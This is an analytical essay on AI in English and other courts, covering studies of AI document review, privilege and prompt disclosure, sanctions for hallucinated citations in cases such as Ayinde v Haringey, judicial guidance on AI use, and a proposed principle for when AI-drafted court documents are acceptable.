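*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with lawyers and billing specialists on a related task, checking law firms' invoices line by line. The best models scored 81% on the F-score, which combines precision and recall, against 43% for the best group of people. The builder's search would score about 82% on the same measure. The researchers worked for a company that sells legal software, and billing lines are much simpler than a company's emails.

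A more relevant test, from the American law firm Redgrave in June 2026, used 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant only if it showed that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Keeling, one of the researchers, says in *Results Are In* that they deliberately chose a difficult collection. That summary appears on the website of Relativity, which sells both tools tested.

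*Gen AI TAR*, by Cameron, compares two ways of reviewing documents. In one, a language model labelled the documents. In the other, ranking software chose which documents a team of 24 people would read. An expert who had not seen either result then read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant ones. Judged against that sample, the model found 88% of the relevant documents and the team found 64%. The model's workflow took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the team's took 1,123 hours. But the model's precision was lower, since about 29% of the documents it selected were relevant, compared with about 39% for the team.

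Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and concluded that the comparison was unfair. In the ranking workflow, a document counted only if the human reviewers also approved it, whereas everything the language model selected counted. When they applied the reviewers' decisions to both, the ranking software's recall was 64% and the language model's was 59.5%. Without those decisions, the figures were 97% and 88%. The 97% is less impressive because the ranking software had sent the reviewers about three-quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman, who helped develop the older methods, also found that a ranking system trained on 2,000 human decisions roughly matched the language model and ran in seconds on ordinary computers.

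The language model's advantage in accuracy therefore looks doubtful, though it saves a lot of labour compared with the 24-person team. This was also a single case about a heavily publicised scandal, which the model may have learned about in training. Still, nothing in either analysis suggests that human reviewers are safer. The human team's quality check reported 100% recall, but it sampled only documents that the ranking software had rejected. The third that the team missed were largely documents that people had read and marked as irrelevant, wrongly in the expert's opinion.

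The expert's opinion was also an imperfect standard. The expert and the human team agreed on only 32% of the documents that either called relevant. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which pairs of professional reviewers agreed on 16% to 35%. After the Redgrave researchers showed the expert the model's reasons for 151 close calls, the expert changed ten from irrelevant to relevant and moved six more to borderline. Cameron points out that no second expert checked these changes, so nobody knows whether they corrected mistakes or the model's reasons were merely persuasive. The researchers also did not test whether those reasons could lead the expert to reverse correct decisions.

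### Why it matters less who made the selection

The argument for letting software choose the documents is that the homeowner wants the builder's emails, and these are equally good evidence whether a paralegal or a program finds them. If the search misses an email, the email still exists and someone can look again. In *Digicel v Cable and Wireless* (2008), an English judge ordered a company to redo its search at an extra cost of about £2 million. A random sample can show whether a search needs to be redone. A court can therefore judge a selection by its errors, and whether a person or a program made it matters much less.

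The claim about what the other side needs is strong, and it separates document review from testimony, since nobody can rerun the neighbour's memory after a chatbot has changed it. The claim about sampling is weaker, because someone has to decide whether each sampled document is relevant, and competent people often disagree. A recall of 91% means the search found 91% of what this reader would call relevant. That is enough to expose a very poor search, but not to choose between two tools whose scores differ by a few points.

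The homeowner also can't see the 88,000 rejected documents. The builder's lawyers draw the sample and read it, although their client would benefit if they found nothing. On this argument, then, it matters less who searches the files and more who checks the search. A lawyer with a duty to the court, or a neutral reader, must still answer for the sample.

The argument does not extend to AI that summarises the documents it finds. Reviewers can check whether each document in a sample is relevant, but checking each sentence of a summary for accuracy may not reveal that it omits an email that changes what the documents show. Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court rules on cost impacts of AI use*, reported that an Australian judge had vacated a hearing to allow time to check AI summaries of more than 7,500 documents. As Cameron notes, Redgrave's test did not cover summaries, chronologies or lists of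 privileged documents, although lawyers can often buy these functions in the same software.

### Privileged documents and rare, decisive ones

Legal privilege allows a party to withhold certain documents, including confidential advice from its lawyers. Suppose 500 of the builder's relevant documents are privileged and the software identifies 98% of them. The other ten go to the homeowner, and one of them may be a letter advising the builder to settle. An English court can stop the homeowner's lawyers from using a letter that reached them by mistake, but if they have read it, they will still know about the advice.

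The argument still partly holds for privilege filters, because their errors can also be sampled. But an average error rate offers little reassurance when a single mistake may do lasting harm, so it makes sense to have a person check the documents most likely to be privileged, such as anything to or from a lawyer, before disclosure. Even ACEDS's article, which predicts that AI will overtake older tools, assumes that parties will still review for privilege.

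A decisive document creates the opposite problem, because the harm comes from missing it. Suppose one email from the builder's site manager says, "Skip the black stuff, we're behind." Recall gives that email the same weight as an invoice for nails, so a search can miss it and still have 91% recall. If the email is among the 88,000 rejected documents, a random sample of 2,000 has about a 1 in 44 chance of including it. Because the email never mentions a roof or a membrane, the software may be more likely to miss it than a typical relevant document.

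People miss such emails too, so the objection is more to relying on averages than to using software. English rules partly address the problem in other ways. The rules that applied in *Pyrrho* suggest reading important people's documents individually. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD*, which governs disclosure in the Business and Property Courts, parties must also disclose documents they know to be harmful to their case. If the site manager tells the company about the email, the company must disclose it, even if a search with 91% recall missed it.

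The homeowner's lawyers may be able to find gaps themselves. ACEDS's article suggests using AI to look for emails that mention an attachment nobody has handed over, or periods when a busy manager apparently wrote nothing. This could help smaller law firms most, because they could never afford to check a large company's documents so closely by hand.

### Secret prompts

A party may refuse to reveal the prompts it used to search its files. Redgrave kept its prompts confidential, so other researchers can examine the results but can't repeat the search. The Civil Justice Council expected disputes over whether parties must hand over their prompts, any revisions to those prompts and the documents used to test them. According to the National Law Review, the English courts may also have to decide whether privilege protects the wording of a prompt.

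The builder's prompts don't matter if both sides agree on what counts as relevant and a proper sample shows that the search worked. But suppose the builder's lawyers tell the AI to find only documents about "promises that the roof would be watertight", and the person who reads the sample applies the same description. The site manager's email then counts as irrelevant in both the search and the sample, and the estimate of recall stays high. The homeowner therefore needs to know how the lawyers defined relevance. If the definition is only in the prompt, they should have to reveal at least that part of it.

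An American court has ordered a party to disclose the AI prompts used in its expert's document search. In a lawsuit over a fuel terminal in Connecticut, the environmental group Conservation Law Foundation hired the historian of science Naomi Oreskes as an expert. Oreskes testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" to find relevant documents. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the district judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for the expert's opinions and upheld an order to disclose them. The group had not kept a complete record of the prompts.

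That reasoning does not automatically apply to the builder's lawyers, because they are not giving an opinion based on the documents they select. When Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) appeared in January, American courts had said little about ordinary review. They had not ruled on whether generative AI may make the final decision about relevance, or on how parties should measure and report its errors. Parties would be wise to keep their prompts whatever courts decide, because they must be able to reconstruct a search to disclose or defend it.

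### Confidential material and outside tools

Even a search with perfect recall and precision can do harm if it sends private documents to a company that keeps them. The builder's files may include its workers' medical records, other customers' addresses and its prices. After disclosure, the homeowner's side holds many of these documents too. New South Wales's ban on using an opponent's material to train AI models addresses this danger.

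American judges have imposed similar limits case by case. *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery* (Smith, 2026) reports that parties may not upload confidential material to an AI tool unless a contract bars the provider from training on it. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) reports that the court barred "open-loop" tools for all material the parties exchanged and required secure, closed systems. Both articles appeared on the blog of Everlaw, which sells document-review software and stands to gain from such rulings.

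The rulings are reasonable, but they may burden people without lawyers more than law firms, which can negotiate a contract with a provider. A homeowner who wants help with 9,000 documents may have only a consumer chatbot on standard terms. Courts could reduce this disadvantage by naming acceptable services or settings, or by asking the better-funded side to provide a secure system for both sides.

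### The review of Practice Direction 57AD

The Civil Justice Council has left the question of lists of documents to the Disclosure Review Working Group, which a senior judge convened in 2024. The group's remit covers the cost and accuracy of disclosure in the Business and Property Courts and the effects of new technology, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Disclosure Review Working Group considering simplification of Practice Direction 57AD*.

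The Disclosure Review Working Group surveyed lawyers, judges and software providers between November 2025 and February 2026 for its *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026). Only 19% of the 215 respondents considered the current rules a success, while 64% did not. Two-thirds said that disclosure now took up a larger share of the cost of a case. In 20 examples, the cost per disclosed document ranged from £4 to £333. Respondents chose whether to take part, so people with complaints may be overrepresented, but the high costs help to explain the interest in AI.

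Only a third wanted technology-assisted review or AI to be compulsory above a certain number of documents. Respondents also asked for clearer guidance on acceptable uses of AI and how to validate the results. Possible reforms include settling whether the rules' references to technology-assisted review cover newer AI, and publishing a best-practice guide. The group has ruled out a simple return to the older rules and hopes to consult on its proposals in late 2026 or early 2027.

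Guidance on validation would be more useful than compulsory AI. For large cases, it could include a requirement that parties write down what they count as relevant and sample the whole collection, including documents that people have already read. This should also apply to parties that use no AI, since Redgrave's human reviewers made mistakes that their own quality check could not detect. In a small case such as the homeowner's, a lawyer could read everything.

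## Responsibility for legal arguments and authority over judicial decisions

Once the builder has handed over its emails, the homeowner's barrister has to argue from them. In the skeleton argument, the barrister might claim that "Skip the black stuff, we're behind" proves a breach of contract, and cite two earlier decisions about builders who cut corners. The barrister never met the site manager and may have let a trainee or an AI write the first draft. But if one of those decisions does not exist, the barrister still has to explain this to the judge.

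Accountability means having to answer for an output and being open to sanction for it. It doesn't depend on having written the output or knowing the facts. A barrister answers for a trainee's draft, while a neighbour who knows the facts better than any lawyer doesn't answer for the legal argument. Accountability also differs from authority to decide. The barrister answers for the argument but can't settle the case. Jurors decide whether a defendant is guilty, but they give no reasons and nobody can punish them for their verdict.

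### Why a judge can ignore who wrote an argument

If the contract required a membrane and the builder left it out, the argument for breach is equally good whether it came from a barrister or a chatbot. The judge and the other side can look up every statute and decision it cites, which they can't do with a witness's memory. A named professional also faces sanctions if a citation is false. These points support the Civil Justice Council's recommendation that lawyers should not have to declare the use of AI in preparing their arguments.

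Verifying citations is the weak point, because courts don't want to check every one themselves and a busy judge will often trust an advocate's account of what a case decided. It therefore matters whether accountability makes lawyers check first, as it is supposed to.

### *Ayinde v Haringey* and the sanctions for invented cases

The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, Frederick Ayinde sued a London council for failing to house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. A charity, Haringey Law Centre, instructed Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister. Her grounds of claim cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to provide accommodation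 during a review, when the Act provides only that it "may" do so.

The council's solicitor could not find the five cases and asked for copies. Forey drafted a reply, which the law centre sent almost unchanged, dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors" and refusing to explain further. Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

Forey denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The High Court thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. It decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her training and supervision, but it referred her and the law centre's supervising solicitor to their regulators.

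In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun sued Qatar National Bank and another company for £89.4 million. He used AI for legal research, and his solicitor relied on the research without checking it. Of the 45 citations they put before the court, 18 were to nonexistent cases, and many of the others did not support the points they were cited for. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge reading the papers.

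The High Court said that a judge can criticise a lawyer publicly, but that this alone will rarely be enough. A judge can also order the lawyer to pay costs, strike out the case or refer the lawyer to a regulator. Referral is likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer cites fake cases. A lawyer can be imprisoned for up to two years for contempt, but only if they knew that the material was false or did not honestly believe that it was true. In the most serious cases, the court can ask the police to investigate for perverting the course of justice, for which the maximum sentence is life. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty to check it as those who do their own, just as they would have to check a trainee's work.

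### Whether accountability is working

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinations, the false material that AI presents as real. The database grew from 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

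The problem may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, though these figures may still rise as more decisions come to light. Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered, and attributes the decline largely to better AI. If better AI is the main reason, the decline is weak evidence that sanctions deter lawyers.

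These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many filings involve AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study that found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. If the share is similar elsewhere, lawyers and litigants file far more AI-assisted documents than appear in Charlotin's database.

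The database also contains only the errors that somebody caught. In each entry, one person failed to check a citation and another, usually an opponent or a judge, did check it. In *Ayinde*, the council's solicitor discovered the fake citations with an ordinary search, and the people responsible had to pay. But prevention had worked badly, and the High Court concluded that professional guidance alone was insufficient.

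A more recent incident supports that conclusion. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. An experienced prosecutor has a great deal to lose from such a mistake, but that threat only helps if the lawyer realises there is something to check.

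An invented case is also the easiest kind of error to catch, because a search for it finds nothing. Forey's claim that the Act "requires" accommodation was harder to catch, because the section exists and the reader has to compare the claim with its wording. Hicks (2026) warns in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI can also produce arguments that quietly harm the client. A barrister who leaves out the homeowner's best point may never be sanctioned, because neither the judge nor the builder has a reason to mention it.

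I think this record shows that accountability corrects obvious errors and penalizes the right people, but prevents fewer errors than courts hoped. It doesn't follow that lawyers should have to declare AI use, since Forey denied using it and would presumably have declared that she hadn't. A rule that lawyers must attach a copy of each case they cite or link to it in an official database would have exposed the problem before she filed anything.

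### People without lawyers

According to Hicks, most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. The argument from professional responsibility doesn't cover these litigants, who have no regulator and no training in checking citations.

People without a lawyer are still accountable to the court in a limited way. A judge can strike out their case or order them to pay costs, but more serious sanctions are harder to use against them. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), as summarised by the High Court, appellants without a lawyer relied on a fake case summary that they said came from their "extensive legal network". The judge reluctantly decided against contempt proceedings because a court was unlikely to be sure that they knew the summary was fake.

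A threat also does little to help someone who doesn't know how to comply. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a taxpayer appealing against a penalty gave the tribunal summaries of nine invented decisions, which she said came from a friend in a solicitor's office. When the tribunal questioned the decisions, she reasonably asked how it could be confident that the tax authority's cases were genuine. The tribunal replied that the authority had supplied full copies, and that the judgments were on free public websites, which she hadn't known existed.

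Courts do not always give these litigants good advice either. In another tax appeal, a tribunal suggested asking the AI not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court doubted that this would materially reduce the risk and said the critical safeguard was to check the output against an authoritative source.

Banning AI would be worse, because many of these people can't get a lawyer and a chatbot may be the only help they have. Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria* reports that the court recognised AI may improve access to justice but held users responsible for any inaccuracies in their documents.

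Courts could make checking easier instead. Suppose the homeowner, now without a barrister, has to paste a link to an official copy of each case into a court form. If the page doesn't exist, the form could reject the citation and explain why. The homeowner would learn that a case was invented before the builder's lawyers spent money looking for it. The form wouldn't catch a real case that the homeowner had described wrongly, so a judge would still have to read the cases that matter.

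### What judges may use AI for

Judges also have "personal responsibility" for all material produced in their name, according to Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, quoted in Today's Family Lawyer's *Judicial guidance on AI*. Their accountability differs from a barrister's. A higher court can overturn a careless decision, but the losing party generally can't sue the judge for it.

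A judge may not let AI decide a case, even if the judge answers for the result as a barrister does for an AI-drafted skeleton argument. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which Birss issued in October 2026, calls for a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports judicial decision-making but does not replace it. AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and "remains fully accountable".

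Within those limits, judges can use AI for many tasks. Pilots have covered transcription, summaries, chronologies, redaction and document analysis. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. Scottish Legal News reported a government plan to test AI assistants that would analyse material for Crown Court judges and identify cases ready for trial.

The Supreme Court of Victoria issued similar guidelines on 14 May 2026. Its judges must not use generative AI for judicial decision-making, but they may use AI to find documents, summarise material, assist with legal research and proofread. Under the guidelines, none of these uses is a substitute for reading or hearing the evidence. Even a summary can affect the result. If it left out the site manager's email, a judge who read nothing else might find for the builder.

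New South Wales is stricter. Chief Justice Bell's *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges* (2024) tell judges not to use generative AI to formulate their reasons, analyse evidence in preparation for them, or edit or proofread a draft judgment. They also tell judges not to submit any part of a draft to an AI program.

A ban on using AI to proofread draft judgments is understandable, because the drafts are highly confidential and corrections can change their meaning, as they can in a witness statement. Lawyers Weekly reports that Justice Kyrou, who heads Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, has warned that Microsoft Copilot's suggested corrections may go beyond typing errors and alter the substance. Changing "may" to "must" in a judgment could create a duty that the judge never intended, and later courts might follow it. Still, a secure tool that suggests one correction at a time would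 deal with most of this risk, so Victoria's rule seems better.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The Act does not prohibit these systems, but their suppliers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Its recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude purely administrative uses, such as anonymising judgments, from the high-risk category. Under the recitals, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain with people.

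### The authority argument

These rules need a justification other than accountability. The most plausible one is that the law gives the decision to a particular judge, whom the state has appointed and made independent of both sides. The homeowner and the builder are entitled to that judge's decision and reasons. If AI makes the decision, they get neither, even if the judge signs it. A judge therefore may not hand over the decision, even to a system that would decide more accurately.

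The claim about what the law says is strong, but it restricts judges more than legislatures, which could change the law and give some decisions to a machine.

A judge's reasons let the losing party see whether the judge considered its best point, and let an appeal court see how the judge reached the result. An AI could write fuller and clearer reasons than a tired judge, but if they aren't the reasons that persuaded the judge, the appeal court will be examining an argument that played no part in the decision.

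The hardest question is whether a judge can make an AI's decision their own by signing it. Suppose the judge listens to the homeowner, the builder and the neighbour for two days. A model then drafts a judgment in the homeowner's favour from the transcript and the documents. The judge reads it slowly, checks every reference, agrees with all of it and signs.

This judge is fully accountable, and has reviewed, verified and approved the draft as the English position statement requires. The ban on displacing judicial reasoning is harder to satisfy. The judge has found nothing wrong with the draft, but that is closer to what an appeal court does. Appeal courts often uphold decisions they might not have made themselves, because they ask whether the decision was open to the trial judge. The homeowner and the builder were owed a judge who asked what the right decision was. A judge may ask that while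 reading a draft carefully, but doesn't have to, and a persuasive draft makes the question easy to skip.

In the English case *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), a judge had copied most of a judgment from the winning side's written submissions. The Court of Appeal strongly disapproved, but it dismissed the appeal because it was satisfied that the judge had considered the issues. Whether the judge considered the issues seems the right test for an AI draft too. A model's draft is less partisan than the winner's submissions, but the losing side still needs to know that the judge thought about its case.

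A decision can be a judge's own even if someone else writes the first draft, as law clerks do for many American judges. A judge who tells a clerk the result and the main reasons, and then corrects the draft, has made the decision. The same should be true with AI, as long as the judge removes any reason that played no part in the decision, even a good one. A judge who wants to use AI drafts could therefore write down a provisional decision and the main reasons for it before opening one. This would take a few minutes in a simple case and much longer in a difficult one, but the judge would spend that time on reasoning he or she owes the parties.

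### The case for letting machines decide

The argument for keeping authority over judicial decisions with people does not depend on AI being bad at law, so it still holds as AI improves. But following it may then mean turning down decisions that are better than a judge's.

A homeowner with a £3,000 claim might wait a year for a short hearing in front of an overworked judge. A model could read the papers and give a reasoned decision the same day at very little cost. It would not get tired, and it could treat similar claims more consistently than dozens of judges. The fair comparison is with the current system, in which many people give up before they get a decision. Rose reported Birss as saying that he wants to consider how civil justice can remain accessible to individuals and small businesses. New Law Journal's *Justice at the algorithm's edge* (2026) mentions proposals for AI-assisted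 decisions in low-value claims.

*UK judge says AI will decide cases* (Sinha, 2026) reports on a speech that Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, gave in Sydney in August 2026. Vos said that AI will inevitably become the decision-maker in some fields in some places, but that lawyers and judges must resist autonomous decisions by machines unless the parties have given fully informed consent.

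The authority argument is much weaker when both parties consent. Parties can already agree to let a private arbitrator decide a dispute, and the arbitrator's authority comes largely from that agreement. If the homeowner and the builder both choose a machine, neither can easily complain that a judge didn't decide. The danger is that the builder will put the choice in the small print of its standard contract. Consent would mean more if the parties gave it after the dispute began, and if a human hearing remained available at a similar price. Even then, someone who agrees only to avoid waiting a year isn't choosing very freely.

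Accuracy is harder to establish in judicial decisions than in document review, because contested cases have no agreed correct answer. Researchers could give the same closed files to several judges and a model to see whether the model disagrees with the judges more often than they disagree with one another. They would also need to look for repeated errors, since a model that misreads a common contract term might do so in thousands of cases. A repeated error is, however, easier to find and correct than the scattered mistakes of many judges.

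The argument for AI decisions is strong enough to justify trying them in low-value disputes that depend on documents, provided both sides consent and the loser can have a judge rehear the case from the start. Having a judge merely check the machine's decision would not be enough, for the same reason that reading a draft carefully may not be enough. It would be a mistake to start with prison sentences or child custody, where the stakes are much higher and people often have no real choice about being in court. The dispute over the leaking roof would also be unsuitable, even if the sum were small, because it depends partly on whose account of the doorstep conversation to believe.

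## Which principle best explains the courts' rules

Each principle so far explains the rules for some documents in a lawsuit but not others. Personal knowledge explains the rule for the neighbour's statement, but not why a judge may not hand a decision to AI, since the judge never saw the roof. A single principle that explained all the rules would help people deal with documents the rules don't mention.

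### Five documents from a warehouse fire

Suppose a fire destroys a furniture company's stock in a rented warehouse, and the company sues the contractor that installed the forklift battery chargers. AI prepares five accurate documents in the case, and the right person checks and signs each one.

- **The night guard's witness statement.** The guard told a solicitor, "There was smoke by the chargers, about two, I think." The AI also had the security footage and wrote, "At 2.07 a.m. I saw smoke rising from the charging bay."
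- **The fire investigator's expert report.** The AI analysed photographs of the burn marks and concluded that the fire started in a charger. The investigator agreed.
- **The contractor's list of documents.** The AI picked 4,000 of the contractor's 60,000 emails and maintenance records, and a proper sample suggests that it found 95% of the relevant ones.
- **The furniture company's skeleton argument.** The barrister looked up every case the AI cited.
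- **The judgment.** The judge read the AI's draft and found nothing wrong with it.

The table shows whether each principle would allow the AI's work. "Silent" means that the principle gives no answer.

| Principle | Guard's statement | Investigator's report | List of documents | Skeleton argument | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | Yes | Yes, if tests on similar fires support the method | Yes | Yes | Yes, if anyone could test it |
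| Personal knowledge | Yes, except "2.07" | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Own words | No | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Testable reasoning | Silent | Yes, if the report shows the working | Silent | Yes | Yes |
| Authority to decide | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | No |
| Combined proposal (below) | No | Only the parts others can check | Yes | Yes | No |
| *English rules, existing or recommended* | *Witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the content* | *AI allowed, with a declaration* | *AI allowed* | *AI allowed, no declaration* | *AI may support the decision but not replace it* |

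Accountability as a principle would permit more than the courts' rules do. A court can punish the guard for lying and the barrister for inventing a case, yet only the barrister may delegate the writing. Reliability is also too permissive, because the AI's version of the guard's statement is more accurate than the guard's own, since the camera's clock was right, and the courts' rules would still bar it.

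The personal-knowledge rule excludes the "2.07" but allows the rest of the sentence if the guard can confirm it from memory. The own-words rule also catches the missing "I think". Neither rule covers the investigator or the judge.

Keeping all six principles and matching each to its own document would describe the existing rules correctly, but nobody would know which principle to apply to a new kind of document.

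In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council used a simpler test of whether AI had generated evidence on which the court would have to rely. This test correctly separates the guard and the investigator, who both give evidence, from the barrister. But it can't explain why the investigator may use AI and the guard may not. The Council said that the distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable uses "are not the same in different contexts", but didn't explain what makes the contexts different.

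### A combined proposal

A better explanation starts with what the reader uses the text for. Samuel Johnson once told his biographer, James Boswell, that testimony is like an arrow from a longbow, which flies only as hard as the archer can pull. An argument is like an arrow from a crossbow, which hits just as hard if a child shoots it. (Johnson credited Francis Bacon with the comparison, but it seems to have come from the chemist Robert Boyle.)

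Extended to the other documents, the idea becomes a proposal with two halves. A text used as evidence of what a person knows, thinks or decides must come from that person. A text used for qualities that others can check may come from anywhere, as long as someone answers for it. The proposal rests on four premises:

1. Readers use some texts to learn what is in a particular person's mind, and others for qualities they can check for themselves, such as whether a case exists.
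2. A text shows what is in someone's mind only if it would have been different had that person known or thought something else.
3. If readers can check a quality for themselves, it doesn't matter who or what produced the text.
4. Readers rarely check everything, so someone has to answer for the rest.

The second premise is the strongest. The AI took "2.07" from the camera, so it would have written the same time even if the guard had been asleep. Although the sentence is good evidence about the fire, it is not evidence of what the guard saw.

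The third is true of qualities that readers can check, but the proposal is easy to stretch to qualities they could check only in theory. The furniture company can't look through the 56,000 records that the contractor's AI rejected, so it depends on whoever is responsible for the contractor's sample.

The first premise is the weakest because readers often use one text in both ways. The judge can check the investigator's measurements but relies on the investigator's judgement about which burn marks matter. The proposal therefore has to apply to each use of a text rather than to the whole document. This helps explain why courts ask experts for a declaration, since a judge who doesn't know which parts came from AI can't tell which parts show the expert's own judgement.

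### Solicitors, speechwriters and remorseful arsonists

Courts accept witness statements drafted by solicitors, which looks like a counterexample. But Dolan and Hill's list of requirements for such a statement does not include writing it oneself. The statement must accurately reflect the witness's own "uninfluenced" evidence, keep to facts and avoid argument. The witness must read it or hear it read, and sign it as true.

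So a statement can "come from that person" even if someone else wrote it. In *Footing* (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the "author" of an utterance, who chooses the words, from the "principal", whose beliefs or position the words express. A witness must always be the principal, but needs to be the author only where the wording is itself part of the evidence, as "I think" is in the guard's account.

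This makes the proposal defensible, but the proposal then doesn't support a rule that applies only to AI. A solicitor's draft and an AI's draft both pass the test in the second premise if they are based on the same careful interview notes.

If a minister reads out a speech promising £50 million for fire brigades, listeners learn what the minister has decided, even if a civil servant or a chatbot wrote every word. This is because a person can decide something by approving a text, whereas approving a statement that they saw smoke doesn't make it true that they saw it.

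Expert opinion falls between the two. The investigator can read the conclusion in the AI's draft, compare it with the burn marks and come to hold that opinion, but can't acquire a memory of the fire from the draft. This explains why the rules for the guard and the investigator differ, which the Civil Justice Council's evidence test did not.

The minister's speech, however, exposes a problem with how the proposal treats judges. If approval is enough to make a decision the minister's own, a judge's signature should also be enough, since a signed judgment shows what the judge decided, whoever drafted it. The proposal can reach the "No" in the table's last column only by adding a premise from the authority argument, that the parties are entitled to have the judge work out the answer. Stating that premise as a second principle is more honest than treating it as part of the meaning of "decides".

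Another reason for caution about the table is that anyone can construct a principle that fits five known answers. The proposal therefore needs testing on documents it wasn't designed for.

The proposal accounts well for letters of remorse. An offender may send the court a letter of apology in the hope of a lighter sentence, and the letter is useful only as evidence of what the offender feels. LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* describes an arson sentencing in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which the court caught the defendant using AI-written letters. AI can write an equally moving apology for an arsonist who feels nothing, so the proposal predicts that the court would object. The article says that many lawyers already ask clients to write these letters by hand, and suggests that clients should at least explain in their own words why the letter reflects their true feelings. The explanation seems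 the better safeguard, because a client can copy out a chatbot's letter by hand.

The proposal explains the rule on statements of case less well. In England, a party can rely on its statement of case as evidence at a hearing before trial if the document carries a statement of truth. Suppose the furniture company uses AI to draft a statement of case, which alleges that its manager warned the contractor in March about an overheating charger. A judge at an early hearing might use this as evidence of what the manager knows. The proposal would then require the allegation to come from the manager, but the Council recommended no declaration for statements of case. This may be a gap in the rules rather than a fault in the proposal. The gap is probably small, because the manager would normally have to make a witness statement for trial.

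The proposal more clearly fails to explain why some American courts require lawyers to declare their use of AI in briefs. Judges can check a brief's citations and arguments themselves, so under this proposal a lawyer who takes responsibility for the brief shouldn't also have to declare that AI helped write it.

### Older rules, fairness and cost

The courts may simply have applied their existing rules to a new tool, without following any general principle. The *FGD* appeal, in which a rape complainant had prepared for cross-examination with AI, supports this view. Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach* reads the judgment as confirming that a witness who uses AI can be impermissibly coached. The court did not need a theory of AI to reach that result, because it could rely on *Momodou*, which was already 21 years old. According to the law firm Dechert, *Momodou* applies equally in civil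 cases.

Much of the English scheme has a similar history. The own-words rule, experts' duties and lawyers' professional obligations all existed before chatbots. This history probably explains how the rules came about better than any principle does. It doesn't settle whether they are good rules, because old rules need justification too. It also can't explain the new parts. No older rule made experts in New South Wales ask permission before using a particular kind of software. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the judges in *FGD* thought the case was "unlikely to be an isolated example". They suggested that police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules might want to consider how to regulate AI.

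Carolino reported that the English working group gave fairness between the parties as one reason for its rule on experts. If the furniture company's investigator secretly uses AI to analyse thousands of photographs, the contractor's expert may not know what to respond to.

But fairness doesn't explain the rest of the scheme. A barrister with an expensive legal AI system also has an advantage over one without it, and the group recommended no declaration there. Equal access wouldn't solve the problem with witnesses either. If the guard and the contractor's electrician both let the same chatbot improve their statements, neither side would have an advantage, but the judge would have two accounts that were harder to trust.

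Cost explains the courts' rules better. The Civil Justice Council wanted AI to make civil justice cheaper and more efficient, and it worried that requiring declarations on lawyers' documents would cause delay. In the United States, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the judiciary's effort to write AI rules is held up by concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of policymaking and how to define AI. Officials are close to shelving the project.

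A declaration about a skeleton argument gives the judge little that reading the argument wouldn't, so even a small burden may be too much. But courts don't always choose the least burdensome option. Letting AI turn the guard's interview into a polished statement would take less work, and the English proposals still discourage it. Burden seems to affect whether a rule is worth having once there is some reason for it, but it doesn't supply that reason.

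### Distrust that may fade

Some of the rules may reflect what AI was like when the courts wrote them. If so, courts should relax them as the tools improve. Neilson (2024), in *‘Not a substitute’*, reported on a December 2024 briefing where Chief Justice Bell explained New South Wales's new practice note. Bell was most concerned about hallucinations and said the court would not tolerate inaccuracy or "laziness". Bell also linked the risks to how mature the technology was, and promised frequent reviews of the note.

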